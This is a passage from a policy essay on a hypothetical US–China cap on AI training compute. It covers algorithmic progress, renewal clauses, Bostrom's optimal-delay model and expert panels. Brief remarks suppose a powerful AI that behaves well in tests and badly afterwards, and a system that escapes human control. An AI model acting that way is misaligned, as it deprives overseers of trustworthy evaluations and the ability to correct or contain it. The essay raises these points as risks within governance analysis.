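| threefold | 243 times |
| sixfold | 7,776 times |

Progress might also slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but the paper finds that the gain may be only 20-fold for very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations. Some improvements evidently help only in larger runs. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would keep the benefit of many existing ones, but developers could not test ideas that work only above it.

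The same study attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain at 2023 scales, in logarithmic terms, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So five years under a cap might bring very little improvement, or one large jump.

A fixed cap on training computing slows AI development even though efficiency gains loosen it over time. Without the cap, computing would grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so the effective computing behind the largest models would grow 15-fold a year. With the cap, effective computing would grow only threefold a year, and a developer would need about 12 years to get as far as an uncapped one would in five.

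Under tacit renewal or a vote to end, the treaty's text continues if nobody acts, but the restriction weakens. To preserve the restriction, the cap's supporters have to get the number lowered. If that takes the agreement of both powers, a government that wants looser limits can get them by refusing each proposal to tighten, without having to object to renewal, withdraw or win a vote. By the third automatic renewal, after 15 years, threefold annual improvement would have loosened the cap by a factor of about 14 million.

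An expire-unless-renewed clause has an advantage here, because the governments must agree every five years to keep the cap and can change the number at the same time. But a government that preferred a weak cap could offer to renew only the old number, and the other government would have to accept it or lose the cap.

Some loosening may be desirable, because a model that was dangerous in the first year might be manageable in the sixth if hospitals, banks and governments had improved their defences. But an unchanged cap loosens as fast as algorithms improve, whether or not those defences have kept up.

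### The fear that a pause would never end

Critics of a pause have the opposite worry, that it might never end. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a short moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending without formally making it permanent.

Bostrom suggests two ways a delay could be extended endlessly. First, people give too much weight to costs that are about to arrive, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. When the launch date for superintelligence comes, leaders may think "not today", and think the same at the next date. Second, leaders could keep postponing even without this inconsistency. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they can expect to live through a delay of some decades, after which a new group in the same position will have its own reasons to wait.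 Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but is more concerned about a coordinated international body with wide discretion over timing. A US–China council fits that description fairly well.

The overhang strengthens this argument. The longer a cap lasts, the more unused chips and untested ideas accumulate, and the more dangerous it becomes to lift. Officials who were nervous about lifting it after five years would have more reason to be nervous after ten. No one can prove that a powerful AI is safe, because it might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so a government that demanded proof might never get it.

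After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months, and they never restarted. Critics sometimes cite this as a warning that temporary limits become permanent, but the suspension would have expired on its own. The reactors stayed shut because parliament voted that summer to abandon nuclear power, which it could have done without a suspension. Biologists, by contrast, paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 and resumed them within about a year under new safety rules. They controlled the pause themselves and could agree on what would make the work acceptable, which may be harder with AI.

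Bostrom's case for keeping any delay short rests on what people would lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. His basic model gives the best delay, *t*, for someone who only wants to maximise the expected remaining lifespan of people alive today:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk that superintelligence would kill everyone if launched now, r is the rate at which safety research reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40 and m₁ at 1 in 1,400. If research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about five weeks for a starting risk of 10 per cent, three years for 20 per cent and seven years for 50 per cent. If the starting risk is 95 per cent and research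 removes only a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 21 years, longer than the first three renewals of the imagined cap would allow.

So the right term depends on two numbers that nobody knows, and on whose interests count. The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this perspective is correct. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is a little unfair, since Bostrom often favours a pause of months or a few years once powerful systems exist. But leaving out future people does push the results towards haste.

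A permanent halt would also need permanent enforcement. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global government needed to enforce a moratorium would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Enforcing a cap of 10²⁴ operations would take far less than a global government at first, because training runs that large need many specialised chips. Enforcement would become harder as algorithms improved. To keep the cap equally strict for five years, inspectors would have to look for training runs 243 times smaller, which far more organisations could carry out. A long-lived cap therefore tends to become either weaker or more intrusive.

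### The fear that it would end too soon

People who worry about a lapse point out that a calendar date has no connection with the danger. The cap would expire in the fifth year even if nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. By then developers may have stockpiled chips, and their algorithms may be hundreds of times more efficient, so suddenly lifting the limit would be more dangerous than at the start. The cap could lapse without either government deciding that this was safe, simply because the two disagreed over the length of the next term.

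Letting a necessary cap expire might also be impossible to correct, because governments may not be able to restore it after somebody has built a system that escapes human control. If a cap turns out to be unnecessary, they can still end it a year late. This difference is the best reason to make a cap continue by default. An unnecessary delay also does permanent harm if people die during it, but most of humanity would survive a delay of a few years.

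A five-year term might also fall at the wrong time. A writer at the AI blog Planned Obsolescence would slow development now and further later, and thinks a pause matters most when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. Bostrom also sees value in a late pause, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing about it. He warns that a pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered.

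For this agreement, a lapse seems a more likely failure than permanence. A permanent halt would need both powers to keep accepting it for decades, while either could end it in months. That would change if leaving became very difficult, or if both governments came to want the halt for reasons of their own, such as fear of mass unemployment.

### Tightening, loosening and who decides

An agreement can account for better algorithms by lowering the cap on a schedule. If the cap fell to a third of its level each year unless both powers voted to stop the reduction, doing nothing would roughly preserve the restriction. But the schedule would often be wrong. After five years, the cap would be about eight times stricter than intended if the computing needed had fallen only twofold a year, and 32 times looser if it had fallen sixfold. MIRI's proposal would give its technical body an emergency power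 to correct such errors, much like the one in the book's treaty.

MIRI would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since efficiency gains loosen the limit. This would slow the loosening, but checking compliance would involve interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside some organisations. Ideas are much harder to track than chips, so the treaty would probably still need a scheduled reduction in the limit.

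Staged relaxation addresses the rush at the end. The cap could rise tenfold each year instead of vanishing on the expiry date, so developers would need about three and a half years to reach the 3,000-fold increase that the current trend implies. Stockpiled chips would be less useful on the first day, and neither power would have to fear a sudden leap by the other. But with threefold algorithmic progress, each tenfold increase in the cap would allow a 30-fold increase in effective computing. The agreement would also have to keep its inspectors for several years after the cap began to rise.

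Somebody has to judge whether the conditions for these steps have been met. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether lifting the limit would substantially raise the risk of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years. Governments might object because they weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently or are more or less cautious than the council. Finke therefore suggests asking narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of problems set in advance.

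In an unfinished proposal from the research group Forethought, a panel of experts would instead decide when a pause starts. If the panel found that AI had begun to speed up technological development dramatically, the United States would pause frontier AI development for one month. During that month, governments would negotiate treaties on AI and other new technologies, and they could extend the pause if they needed longer. Basing the start date on what AI can do answers part of the objection to a fixed term, but the panel might trigger the pause too early or too late.

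A judge can also be too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* exaggerates when it describes America's nuclear regulator as having prevented major accidents by preventing new plants, since reactors already under construction kept opening into the 1990s and one at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. But people blame regulators for accidents far more often than for useful things that nobody built, and a panel on AI would face the same pressure.

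A panel's power could be limited by letting it set the default instead of making the final decision. If it found that the conditions were met, the cap would rise unless both powers voted to keep it. If it found that they weren't, the cap would stay unless both voted to raise it. This resembles the Iran snapback, in which a notification reversed the default. The two powers would still have to agree on who sat on the panel and what a tied vote meant.

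Finally, the agreement could make it easier to lower the cap than to end it, by letting either power lower it alone but requiring both to end it. Suppose that each power has a 0.6 chance of wanting to lower the cap at a given review. If both must agree, the chance that they lower it is 0.36 at one review and 0.05 at three reviews in a row. If either can lower it alone, those chances are 0.84 and 0.59.

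China, as the country behind, might keep lowering the cap to hold back the United States. The agreement could prevent this by letting either power, acting alone, lower the cap only enough to offset measured progress in algorithms. The two governments would then argue about the measurements, and with estimates as far apart as twofold and sixfold a year, each could find an expert to support its position. A power that kept losing those arguments could still leave the agreement with six months' notice.
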